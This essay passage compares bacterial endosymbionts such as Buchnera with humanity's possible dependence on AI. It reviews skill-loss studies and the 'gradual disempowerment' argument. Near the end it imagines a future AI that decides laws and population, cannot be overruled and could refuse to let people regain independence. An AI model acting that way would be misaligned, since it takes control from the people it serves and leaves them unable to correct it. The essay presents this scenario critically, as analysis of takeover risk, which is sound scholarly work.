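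### A model of dependence and joint reproduction

Partners can depend on each other completely without reproducing together. Fig trees need certain wasps for pollination, and the wasps need figs to develop, but the trees and wasps produce their offspring separately. In *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025) built a mathematical model that treats dependence and joint reproduction separately to study which evolves first.

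The model has three populations: free-living hosts, free-living symbionts and pairs made of one of each. Free-living partners can join up, and pairs can break apart. Each partner has two traits, both between 0 and 1. The first, obligacy (*θ*), is how far it has given up growing alone in favour of growing in a pair. The second, adhesion (*α*), is how strongly it tends to stay in the pair and reproduce in step with its partner. With H for host and S for symbiont, the main rates are

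host's growth alone = *r*ₕ(1 − *θ*ₕ)

symbiont's growth alone = *r*ₛ(1 − *θ*ₛ)

pair's growth = *r*ₚ*θ*ₕ*θ*ₛ*α*ₕ*α*ₛ

rate at which pairs break apart = *d*(1 − *α*ₕ*α*ₛ)

where *r*ₕ, *r*ₛ, *r*ₚ and *d* are the highest values each rate can take. The product *θ*ₕ*θ*ₛ measures mutual dependence, and *α*ₕ*α*ₛ measures reproductive cohesion, the degree to which the two reproduce as a unit. A transition in individuality is complete when both products equal 1.

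Partners can depend heavily on each other and still rarely reproduce together. If both obligacies are 0.8 and both adhesions are 0.2, each partner grows alone at a fifth of its highest rate, and mutual dependence is 0.64. But cohesion is only 0.04, so pairs break apart at 96% of the highest possible rate and reproduce at less than 3% of their highest rate.

Athreya and colleagues started all four traits at zero, introduced small mutations and let each mutation spread if its carriers did better than the rest of the population. Dependence rose faster than cohesion because how well a partner grows alone depends only on its own obligacy, while the effect of its adhesion depends on the other partner's adhesion too. If the host's adhesion is 0.1, a symbiont that raises its own adhesion by 0.1 increases cohesion by only 0.01.

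When obligacy evolved by itself, the symbiont usually became completely dependent before the host did. The model assumes that symbionts multiply faster and reach larger numbers, so more mutations arise among them and they evolve faster. If either partner in a pair could die and leave the other free, the host also became completely dependent, provided that both had started with enough obligacy. If instead partners in a pair could produce free-living offspring, the host evolved back towards independence while the symbiont stayed dependent.

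Giving up independent growth could even increase the number of free-living symbionts. In one set of simulations, the environment could support 200 symbionts living alone. Once they could no longer reproduce alone, the model's equations give a stable number of 1,250 free-living symbionts, because pairs kept breaking apart and releasing more. Dependence evolved only when there was enough room for pairs. With the values used in one set of tests, the predicted threshold was room for 40 pairs. Dependence failed to evolve when there was room for 10 and evolved when there was room for 50.

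If the model is right, a bacterium can spend a long time unable to live alone while still reproducing separately from its host. *Buchnera* may be near the end of that stage. It depends completely on its aphid host and passes only from mother to offspring, but Athreya and colleagues' definition of cohesion also requires the partners' replication to be coupled. *Buchnera* cells divide many times while one aphid grows up, so the coupling is loose.

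Athreya and colleagues compared ten well-studied symbioses and concluded that the information could not show whether real partnerships developed in the order they predicted, because it describes only how the partners live now. One of the ten, the deep-sea tubeworm *Riftia*, cannot live without bacteria that it picks up from the sea in each generation. This is dependence without joint reproduction, as the model allows. But the host is dependent while the bacteria can live alone, so the symbiont does not always become dependent first.

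The model also leaves out much of what happens in an aphid. In the model, each host takes up a fixed group of symbionts once, and they do not multiply or compete inside it. The model omits the random gene losses that make real endosymbionts more dependent. The result that dependence evolves before cohesion applies only to the early stages of a partnership, so it cannot be used to predict whether *Buchnera* will ever become fully coupled to the aphid.

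### Persistence without reproduction

According to Stencel, the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard proposes measuring the evolutionary success of a community of several species by how long it persists, not by how many offspring it leaves. This measure suits cases where offspring are hard to count. A grove of quaking aspen can look like hundreds of trees but grow from one root system, so it may be more useful to ask how long the grove lasts than how often it reproduces.

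Stencel thinks the change is unnecessary. He accepts that persistence may be a good long-term sign of fitness, but he prefers to count offspring within each population, even if this means that the fitness of different species cannot always be compared. Godfrey-Smith makes a point about metamorphosis that also limits Bouchard's approach. If the members of a population can last or disappear but never multiply, they can differ in success only if the population shrinks. Selection can then remove the less durable members but cannot make more of the durable ones.

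The biologist W. Ford Doolittle argues that persistence alone can contribute to evolution, because something that lasts longer has more time to acquire further traits that help it last. He and the philosopher Austin Booth also distinguish a biological process from the organisms that carry it out, like a song from its singers. The process may continue for a very long time while one species after another takes part in it.

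When a fungus replaces *Vidania* in a planthopper, the insect still gets its amino acids and keeps its way of life, but *Vidania* has died out in that line of planthoppers. Persistence without reproduction is therefore a sensible measure of whether a partnership survives, but it is misleading when applied to a particular partner.

### Four hard cases

The first case is a genome that shrinks one gene at a time until it reaches the theoretical limit of three genes. No single loss breaks the line of descent, so by the simple argument the lineage persists throughout. The stricter conditions fail at different stages. Endosymbionts tend to lose control of their membranes first and parts of their machinery for making proteins later. Even with three genes left, the remnant could vary, pass on its mutations and undergo selection.

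A structure descended from a bacterium can persist even after it loses its last genes. *Endosymbiosis* gives the example of *Henneguya salminicola*, a relative of jellyfish that lives in salmon. It has an organelle that descends from a mitochondrion but has no DNA. The organelle continues the lineage, but it has no genes of its own to mutate, so it can no longer evolve separately from its host. There may be no exact point at which a bacterium that is losing genes stops being an organism, but the bacterium at the start of the process is still different from the organelle at the end.

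Where the lost genes went also matters. Many genes of the bacterium that became the mitochondrion moved into the host's nucleus, where, as Gruber notes, they now follow the host's rules of inheritance. These genes have survived outside the bacterial lineage. Most of *Buchnera*'s lost genes seem to have disappeared, since researchers have found no working gene from *Buchnera* in the pea aphid's chromosomes. *Buchnera*'s own genome retains far more of its ancestor's genes than the mitochondrion's does, but the difference is smaller, and might even be reversed, if genes in the nucleus count too.

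In the second case, a lineage splits into types of cell that work only together, as *Hodgkinia* has in some cicadas. Each type has its own unbroken line of descent, so there are now several lineages where there was one. The ancestor's set of working genes persists only in the whole collection, and only while every type reaches each egg. If one essential type is lost, the others may go on dividing for a while, but they will die out with the cicadas that carry them. *Hodgkinia* has persisted as several things if one follows the cells, but as one if one follows the full set of functions.

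Unrelated bacteria can form a similar patchwork. According to *Endosymbiosis*, some of the pathways that *Tremblaya* uses combine parts from *Moranella*, the bacterium inside it, with parts encoded by mealybug genes that came from other bacteria. These bacteria have no common ancestor whose full set of genes could persist in the collection, but the partners together maintain a way of making nutrients.

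A bacterium might also die out after its host acquires genes for making the same nutrient and no longer needs the bacterium. Most such genes in sap-feeding insects came from other bacteria, and in that case nothing of the endosymbiont survives. If the genes came from the endosymbiont itself, a few of its genes would survive in the insect's chromosomes. This would be a limited form of genetic continuity, but people would not normally say that an extinct species had survived because another organism's genome contained a few of its genes.

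The last case is the exchange of one strain for an equivalent one. Researchers have replaced the *Buchnera* in some pea aphids with a different strain of the same species. If the two strains made amino acids equally well, the aphids might grow and reproduce just as before. *Buchnera* would persist as a species, and so would its function, but the old strain would be gone from that line of aphids. If it lived nowhere else, it would be extinct.

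In all four cases, even when the facts are clear, whether the bacterium survives depends on whether survival means the persistence of a line of cells, a set of genes, a self-maintaining organism or a function. For *Buchnera* today, these mostly persist together, which is why the simple argument seems convincing. But when another symbiont replaces the original, the function continues without the original lineage, and after extreme gene loss a lineage can continue without being a self-maintaining organism.

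### Success, welfare and the "weaker partner"

None of these conditions concerns welfare, which is how good or bad a life is for the organism living it. Fitness is a measure of descendants, and it often does not match welfare. Farmed chickens number in the billions, far more than their wild ancestors ever did, but this does not show that they live well. A person without children may have an excellent life. Godfrey-Smith writes that biology has a fairly good understanding of metabolism, reproduction, development and evolution, but not of experience and consciousness. A complete account of *Buchnera*'s evolutionary success would therefore not answer the question of its welfare.

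Most people would say that a bacterium has no welfare, because there is no good evidence that it feels anything. When biologists write that a symbiont and its host have shared interests, they usually mean that the same changes would increase the number of descendants of both. Some philosophers hold that every living thing has a good of its own, even if it feels nothing. On that view, a bacterium might be worse off with a damaged membrane or misfolded proteins. But this good would still differ from fitness, because a mutation could damage the cell and spread anyway.

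If host and bacterium have become one individual, it is also harder to call one the winner and the other the loser. A body's liver cells work for the whole and leave no descendants of their own, but it would be odd to say that the body exploits them, because what matters for evolution is how many offspring the animal has. Stencel therefore objects to describing endosymbionts as slaves, as some biologists have. A slave is a separate individual whom someone else forces to work, and a fully merged bacterium would have no separate evolutionary success for the host to take away.

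A bacterium that merged completely with its host could no longer be called the "weaker partner", because there would no longer be two partners to compare. The merged whole would be the stronger individual, and the bacterium would be one of its parts, without having regained any of the abilities it had lost. "Weaker partner" still fits *Buchnera* and *Vidania* in one important respect, because some aphids and planthoppers have lost these bacteria and live on with other microbes, while neither bacterium can live without its insect. The description fits mitochondria less well, although at least one single-celled organism has lost them.

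## The comparison with humans who depend on AI

Evolutionary biologists have suggested that people and artificial intelligence could come to depend on each other as a cell and its mitochondria do, with people in the role of the mitochondria. They mainly ask whether people and AI could become one individual. Whether people would lose abilities the way endosymbionts lose genes is a separate question, and researchers have begun to measure skill loss among AI users.

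### Published comparisons

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, set out an early version of the idea in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). He imagined a society that requires everyone to carry an AI device and gives each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Pairs of person and device would differ, some would leave more children than others, and the children would resemble their parents in both respects. Natural selection could then act on the pair. Rainey expects that this would make person and device more dependent on each other, until they would stay together without the rule.

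He illustrates the effect of such a rule with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, identical except that one glows red and the other green. Researchers grew mixtures of the two in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to an equal balance, both strains persisted. The strains did not need each other, but the researchers' rule made each strain's survival depend on the other's presence.

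Thirty-five rounds took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations would take nearly 900 years. Developers also replace AI systems so often that an algorithm a child inherited would be out of date long before that child had children.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider an AI system that has no offspring, is spread through the world's institutions, learns from people and shapes what they do. Their model is the merger of two microbes that produced the first complex cell. They imagine a future in which people supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). They hope that studying past mergers will help people steer this one and keep their agency (Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*,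 2025).

Unlike *Buchnera*, which came from outside its host, AI was made by people. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* ("autogenic" means arising from within), argues that this would not protect people from losing control. When the first complex cells formed, one microbe gave rise to the control centre, while the other lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion. Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the lineage that starts such a merger will control it, so people could end up necessary but subordinate. Rainey also concludes that an AI system without offspring would change how selection acts on people but would not create a new individual, because the combination of people and AI would not reproduce.

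The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is working out how biologists could recognise a merger, not predicting one. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that even a combination that evolved as a unit would need further organisation to count as a single mind.

Others treat the mitochondrion as a model to copy. In one version of this argument, people could have five long-term relationships with AI, as an adversary, a slave, an isolated mind, a god or a partner. If AI is a god, people depend on a few AI systems that plan and control most of what matters. Partnership is supposedly the only stable relationship that still includes people, because neither side could survive without the other. Insect history gives this limited support, since fungi replaced *Vidania* in some planthoppers despite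 a very long mutual dependence.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, based on economics and politics. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over what happens to humans. They argue this could happen without a plot by AI systems or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

Kulveit's team starts with why economies, states and cultures mostly serve people now. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and pass on ideas, and the team thinks this need may matter more than the deliberate steering. If AI does the same jobs better or more cheaply, the need disappears and people lose much of their bargaining power. The team cites states that live on oil revenue. A government that does not need its citizens'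 taxes can pay the army and the elite to stay loyal and has less reason to listen to anyone else.

Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide. States face similar pressure from their rivals. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on them.

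Kulveit's team describes a milder outcome in which people stay wealthy, perhaps through investments or public payments, but have little say in how the economy develops. In a more severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument does depend on further progress, but only until AI can replace people in most of the roles that give them influence. A harder question for Kulveit's team is whether people would also lose their formal power. Voters can keep the right to vote after their labour has lost its value, and the oil states show only that such rights are weaker when a government has another source of income.

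### The comparison as an argument

Applied to people and AI, the history of endosymbionts becomes an argument with five premises:

1. A service supplied from outside makes one's own ability unnecessary.
2. Unused abilities decay.
3. The loss is irreversible.
4. The host keeps the dependent because it supplies something the host needs.
5. Selection on the host limits how far the dependent can decay.

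Premises 1 to 3 describe how dependence develops, while 4 and 5 explain how a dependent can survive for a long time. The argument can therefore fail because people keep or recover their abilities, which would be reassuring, or because they lose those abilities and then have nothing to protect them, which would be alarming.

### When an ability becomes unnecessary

People who receive an answer from an AI system often need to know whether it is right, whereas an endosymbiont does not need to judge the arginine it receives from its host. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites an experiment in which consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19% less likely to solve a task beyond the model's abilities. To catch such errors, a person needs some of the skill that the AI was meant to replace. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models make fewer errors of this kind. The need to check answers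 is a good reason to keep a skill only while people can check them better than another AI system can.

It also matters whether an ability has become unnecessary for individuals or for humanity as a whole. Most people cannot grow their own food or repair a power station, and they manage because others can. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* discusses how the ecologist Yohay Carmel uses this inability to live apart as one test of whether societies have become evolutionary individuals. No small group today could reproduce all the skills it depends on, but this has not made humanity dependent on anything outside itself. People would be in the endosymbiont's position only if no group of them could still do the work, much as a gene is lost to *Buchnera* only when no *Buchnera* cell has it.

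People can also give up an ability too early. If students and employers expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to pay for training in it now, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. The resulting shortage of skilled people then makes AI more necessary. Bacteria cannot give up a gene in anticipation, because selection keeps it for as long as they need it. In this respect, people's foresight could make them dependent sooner.

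### Evidence of skill loss

An unused gene decays because nothing removes the mutations that break it. A person's skill can fade without practice, or it may never form. Most of the recent experiments measure whether people form a skill, and the results depend heavily on how they use the AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In two of them, participants worked through fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants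 could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers.

The second experiment removed this bias by first testing everyone's unaided performance. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% of the final problems and people without AI solving 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most of the loss was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this. In the third experiment, AI users also did worse unaided on reading comprehension.

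Each session lasted about 15 minutes or less, and wrong answers carried no penalty. The people without AI had also just practised on a dozen similar problems. The experiments are therefore good evidence that asking AI for answers replaces practice, but they cannot show that months of AI use would destroy a skill someone already has.

Other experiments fit this reading. Yao describes one in which secondary-school students with ordinary access to ChatGPT did 48% better in mathematics practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints raised practice marks without lowering exam marks. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by people who had not asked. Those who asked may have been weaker at the puzzles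 to begin with, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference.

Medicine provides evidence about people who already had a skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies without AI before they began to use such a system routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this drop as a signal that needs confirming, because the study had no control group and something else may have changed between the two periods.

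Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same loss in a later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

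| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the team adjusted for differences between patients, neither group found polyps significantly more or less often in the last period than in the first. Individually, six doctors found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five more often and two about as often. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, so the trial could have missed a moderate decline. The less experienced doctors also gained up to two years of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a decline.

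The earlier study measured how doctors did in colonoscopies without AI while they were still using it in others. Pedersen's team measured doctors' performance after the AI was gone, and suggests that the loss may fade once people stop using AI. If so, the loss is more like a change in habits of attention than the loss of a gene.

People can also learn from using AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. Yao mentions a call centre where workers who had used an AI assistant remained faster than before even when it stopped working. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed a control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers did not improve on average,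 but more of them did either very well or very badly. Nothing comparable happens to *Buchnera*, because the arginine it receives carries no information about how to make arginine.

These studies cover only a few tasks, over periods ranging from minutes to a few years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that they do not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies can see how millions of people use AI but not what those people could do without it, and experiments that measure unaided skill cover only small groups. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for people who let AI do their work but doubtful for people who use it to learn.

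### Whether people could relearn

The third premise fits people worst. A bacterium sealed inside insect cells cannot get a lost gene back, and all its descendants inherit the loss, whereas children do not inherit their parents' lack of skill or knowledge. Every generation starts out unable to read, and learns if it has books, a reason to make the effort, and teachers, which could include AI.

Relearning a skill is still hard even when records exist, because some skills pass mainly from one practitioner to another. Yao cites research on robotic surgery, in which the expert controls the instruments from a console and needs less help from a trainee. The approved way of learning to operate stopped working, and only some trainees found another. If a profession stopped training people today and its youngest members were 25, the last of them would retire in about 40 years. After that, beginners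 would have to rebuild the skill from texts, recordings and whatever AI could show them.

Lost influence may be harder to recover than lost skill, and Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence effectively irreversible. Suppose a million people learned to do accounts by hand again. Companies would still have no reason to hire them if AI did the work for less, and these people could not easily change the rules if governments had stopped depending on them. Even a well-educated population might have no bargaining power. The comparison with *Buchnera*, which lost its independence by losing genes, obscures the possibility that people could lose theirs while keeping all their skills.

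### What people would supply

*Buchnera* has lasted because it makes amino acids that aphids need. At present, AI depends on people to build its computers, run the power stations, write much of what it learns from, and pay for it. An AI system that harmed people badly enough to stop this work would also harm itself.

This protection lasts only as long as nothing else can do the work. Supplying reproduction and energy, as Rainey and Hochberg suggest people would, would not protect them much. Human reproduction makes more humans, which is useful to an AI system only if it needs humans for something else. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy, but AI runs on electricity, and people are needed only to keep the power stations working, which robots could in principle do too. Human bodies and brains are the best tools for very few goals, so an AI system that kept people only as tools would probably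 replace them eventually.

People could be easier to replace than *Buchnera*. An aphid can switch to another microbe only if one happens to enter it and make the right nutrients, which might take 100 million years. Companies, however, are deliberately trying to build machines that do what people do.

But people could also survive without supplying anything. Societies support infants, the very old and people too ill to work, because others care about them and the law protects them. Owners can live on the income from their property. An AI system might look after people because its developers trained it to, or because people still owned it and could enforce their claims. None of these reasons applies to an aphid, which does not care about its bacteria and cannot make promises to them.

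Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim about people, although it is true of endosymbionts. If people no longer supplied anything, their survival would depend on AI systems still caring about them or laws still binding those systems. Whether such a life would be worth having is a separate question.

### Selection on the host

The closest human equivalent of selection among insects is competition among companies, states and cultures. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition used to limit harmful ideas, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others.

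Competition protects human abilities only where they still affect who wins. A company whose staff have forgotten how to program will fail if the AI stops working, but if the AI keeps working it may do better than a rival that pays for training. Kulveit's team expects the same of ideologies, which can persist however badly they harm people once AI systems can spread them without human help.

Competition could also favour the wrong traits. Rainey suggests that companies might store their routines and decisions in AI systems, copy these into new companies and recruit new staff around them, which would give companies something like offspring. Companies would probably hire and keep people who complied with the AI's decisions, so selection would preserve compliance even if skill and independent judgement declined.

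Another difficulty is that selection among hosts requires many hosts, as in the model by Lynch and colleagues. If one AI system coordinated the whole world, as in Rainey and Hochberg's scenario, there would be no other world to take over after a failure. Several separate AI systems and many independent countries would allow more selection, but competition would push each country to depend on AI sooner.

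People can create a substitute by testing themselves. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. The website hosts programming practice and contests and does not enforce a ban on AI. Some of these users also entered international contests that forbid AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for possible signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections.

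Among users not linked to the supervised contests, those with stronger traces of AI use gained less skill, by about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant link among users who did enter the contests. Among newer entrants who reached the university contest, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores, though the result was borderline (*p* = 0.055). Yao's explanation is that qualifying rounds without AI let through people who learn from AI and keep out those who only copy its answers. Better programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt, with or without AI, so the traces are an uncertain sign of AI use.

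An exam can select for a skill the economy does not need, just as schools still teach arithmetic even though calculators exist. But people have to decide to hold the exam and make its results count, whereas selection among aphids happens without anyone deciding on it. Premise 5 therefore holds for people only if they arrange it.

### AI as the endosymbiont

The roles can also be reversed, with AI as the endosymbiont and human society as the host. An earlier version of Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* used the term "synthetic endosymbiosis" for AI that people make, pass on to their children and eventually need in order to develop normally. In the essay *The Next Great Symbiosis*, the molecular geneticist Levinson (2025) proposes that AI could become a "new cognitive organelle". People would provide purpose, ethics and experience, and AI would provide the ability to find patterns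 and combine ideas.

This version describes the present better. Humanity managed without AI until recently and could do so again, with some losses, while no AI system could last long without people to run its computers. People also control how AI systems multiply, since developers decide which to copy, change or delete. A company that needs AI can usually switch suppliers, much as an aphid lineage can replace *Buchnera* with another microbe.

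A host can become dependent too, as aphids did on *Buchnera*. Similarly, a hospital that designed its work and staffing around AI could become unable to operate without it, even though hospitals ran without AI for centuries. Faults in the AI would then limit what the hospital could survive, just as *Buchnera*'s sensitivity to heat limits the temperatures aphids can survive. The call-centre workers who stayed fast during outages had not become this dependent.

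In other ways AI is a poor match for an endosymbiont. *Buchnera* has lost abilities throughout its time in aphids, while AI systems have gained them. One AI system can work for millions of organisations at once and, unlike an endosymbiont, can move to a new one without its host reproducing. Its developers can also restore a lost ability.

Rainey's earlier version mentions a closer match, the peroxisome, a small compartment that complex cells build from their own genes. It has no DNA of its own, passes to new cells when the old one divides, and has become essential to the cell's chemistry. Language is similar, since people made it, every child acquires it and society could not work without it. Neither has interests that could conflict with those of its makers. Whether AI has such interests is one of the main points of disagreement, and the example of language would be reassuring only if it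 does not. Something that arises within an organism can also harm it. Rainey gives the example of contagious cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils, which began as an animal's own cells and now spread from one animal to another.

Both versions of the comparison could be right, at different times. AI may depend on people at first, then stop once machines can build and repair other machines. If people had reorganised their lives around AI by then, they would be the only dependent partner. No known endosymbiont has gone through such a reversal, because none has regained the ability to live alone.

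### Time, foresight and terms set in advance

*Buchnera* lost genes over many millions of years, whereas AI could change most kinds of office work within a few decades. That is too fast for human genes to change much, so people would keep the inborn capacity to learn whatever they had stopped doing. It also leaves institutions little time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies took decades to recognise the harms of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and they expect AI to produce subtler versions of these harms faster.

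Unlike bacteria, people can foresee dependence, but foresight may not be enough to prevent it. A manager may know that junior staff learn nothing when AI does their work, and still have to use it to match a competitor's costs. Foresight helps most when one decision binds everyone. If all doctors must pass a licensing exam without AI, for example, no hospital loses out by training its staff.

The greatest difference may be that people can set conditions before they come to depend on AI. The bacteria that entered the ancestors of aphids could not, and their later protections evolved by accident. People can require human approval for major decisions, spread control among several AI systems, and design AI tutors that give hints before answers. Kulveit's team also proposes measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking the share of company decisions that AI makes, so that people notice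 a decline while they can still respond.

Norway is evidence that such preparation can work. It earns a great deal from oil but is not the kind of oil state that Kulveit's team describes. It was a democracy for decades before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens. However, Norwegians could keep enforcing their rules after the oil money arrived because the state still needed them as workers, soldiers and officials. Rules for AI would have to hold after the state stopped needing people in these roles, when people who rely on AI might no longer be able to enforce the rules. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for this.

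## Whether survival as dependents would count as humanity surviving

A bacterial lineage can persist as an unbroken line of cells after it has lost the ability to maintain itself. People could have a similarly mixed outcome, but theirs is harder to judge because human lives can go well or badly for the people living them. "Humanity survives" can mean at least five things:

- People go on existing.
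- They live well.
- They govern themselves.
- They could recover their independence if they lost it.
- Their long-term possibilities stay open.

A people's autonomy and its survival do not always go together. The Norse settlers of Greenland largely ran their own affairs for more than four centuries and then disappeared. Estonians lost their independence when the Soviet Union annexed the country in 1940, but they kept their language, their schools and the memory of having had a state, and became independent again in 1991.

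### A future of well-kept dependents

Suppose eight billion people are alive in 2200. AI systems run the farms, hospitals, courts and power stations, and nobody goes hungry. People usually live to about 110. They fall in love, play football, write novels for one another and bring up children. Town councils still choose where to put a park, but one AI system decides everything larger, including the laws, the size of the population, the direction of research and what happens beyond Earth. It explains its decisions and often changes them when people complain. But nobody can overrule it, and no group of people knows enough to run a power grid.

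These people plainly exist, but whether they live well depends partly on what makes a life good. Philosophers commonly distinguish three answers. If a good life consists of pleasure, they do about as well as anyone ever has. If it consists of getting what one wants, they also do well, although people often stop wanting what they cannot have, and an AI system that helps to raise children could shape what they want. If it consists of goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, they do well in some ways and worse in others. Their friendships are real, but an AI could have matched any of their achievements in less time. That may matter less than it seems, since people still admire chess grandmasters decades after computers became better at chess.

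They make their own decisions only about parks. They could not recover their independence, because they lack the skills and the AI could refuse. Training might rebuild the skills, but the AI could still refuse. People will not choose among their long-term possibilities, which may be splendid or poor.

### Choosing it and being able to leave

The verdict changes if people chose this life, and changes more if they can end it.

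| | Do people govern themselves? | Could they recover independence? | Are their possibilities open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not chosen, cannot leave | No | No | Only if the AI keeps them open |
| Chosen, cannot leave | Only when they chose | No | Only if the AI keeps them open |
| Not chosen, can leave | In part, since they can end the arrangement | Yes | Mostly |
| Chosen, can leave | Yes, much as a town does when it hires a manager | Yes | Mostly |

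A choice to become dependent would lose force with time. If humanity had voted for the arrangement in 2100, an 18-year-old voter who lived to 110 would have died in 2192. By 2200 nobody alive would have agreed to it, and those who disliked it would be no better off than if a conqueror had imposed it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would give up the freedom that justified letting him choose. Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but later generations can amend them.

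In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes "handover", a vision common among AI developers in San Francisco in which people live in comfort while AI sets the direction of their civilisation. She doubts that people would have a choice, and finds it hard to see where most of humanity would consent.

Humanity as a whole has to be able to leave. If one family can move to an island run by people, but the AI controls the sea around it and could close the island tomorrow, humanity has gained little. People would need engineers, farmers and doctors who could take over, and an AI that would let them. They would also have to practise, perhaps by having one region run itself without AI for a month each year. If more patients died in its hospitals every time, people would learn how dangerous leaving would be, and might well stop practising as a result.

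### Existential catastrophe without deaths

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk to include, besides extinction, anything that threatens "the permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. The other existential catastrophes he lists are permanent stagnation, ruin after a good start, and "flawed realisation", in which a civilisation reaches the height of its technology but in a way that is badly and irreparably flawed. A future in which humans survive as dependents might belong in that last group.

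In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the set of futures still open to it. One of his examples is an unrecoverable dystopia, a bad state of the world that people cannot escape. A few people might force it on the rest, it might come about although nobody wanted it, or most people might want it, perhaps because they are mistaken about what is good.

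A happy world could count as a catastrophe by Bostrom's own numbers. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of human life, or 10³² lives of the same length. If an AI kept people content on Earth for a billion years and let nothing of value happen elsewhere, at most one in 10¹⁶ of the possible lives would take place.

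Anyone who thinks it is no loss when possible people are never born will reject this sum. They could still call the imagined future a catastrophe, but for another reason, such as the value of people choosing their own future.

Neither definition mentions self-government. Bostrom refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AI, and Ord says "humanity" should cover any new kinds of moral agent that people create. If the AI filled the galaxy with flourishing lives, human or artificial, the potential might be fulfilled even if people never governed themselves again. Both definitions also require the loss to be lasting, so a dependence that people could really end would not be an existential catastrophe, however complete it was.

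### Freedom under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom implies that these people would have suffered a grave loss even if the AI never mistreated them. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit revives an idea from the Roman republic and its later admirers, arguing that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, whether or not that power is ever used. A slave, for example, is unfree even if a kindly master lets him do as he likes. Pettit calls this condition domination and defines freedom as its absence.

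Pettit's later example is Nora, in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, dotes on her and forbids her almost nothing except macaroons. But law and custom in nineteenth-century Norway allow him to forbid much more, so she does as she likes only as long as he lets her. People in Nora's position often learn to flatter, watch the other person's mood and keep quiet about what they want. On Pettit's view, Nora would be unfree even if she did none of this.

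The people of 2200 are in the same position. The AI listens to them, but if its values changed in 2300, they could do nothing about it. Besides facing this practical danger, they have also lost standing, even if the AI's values never change, because they have their liberties as favours from the AI.

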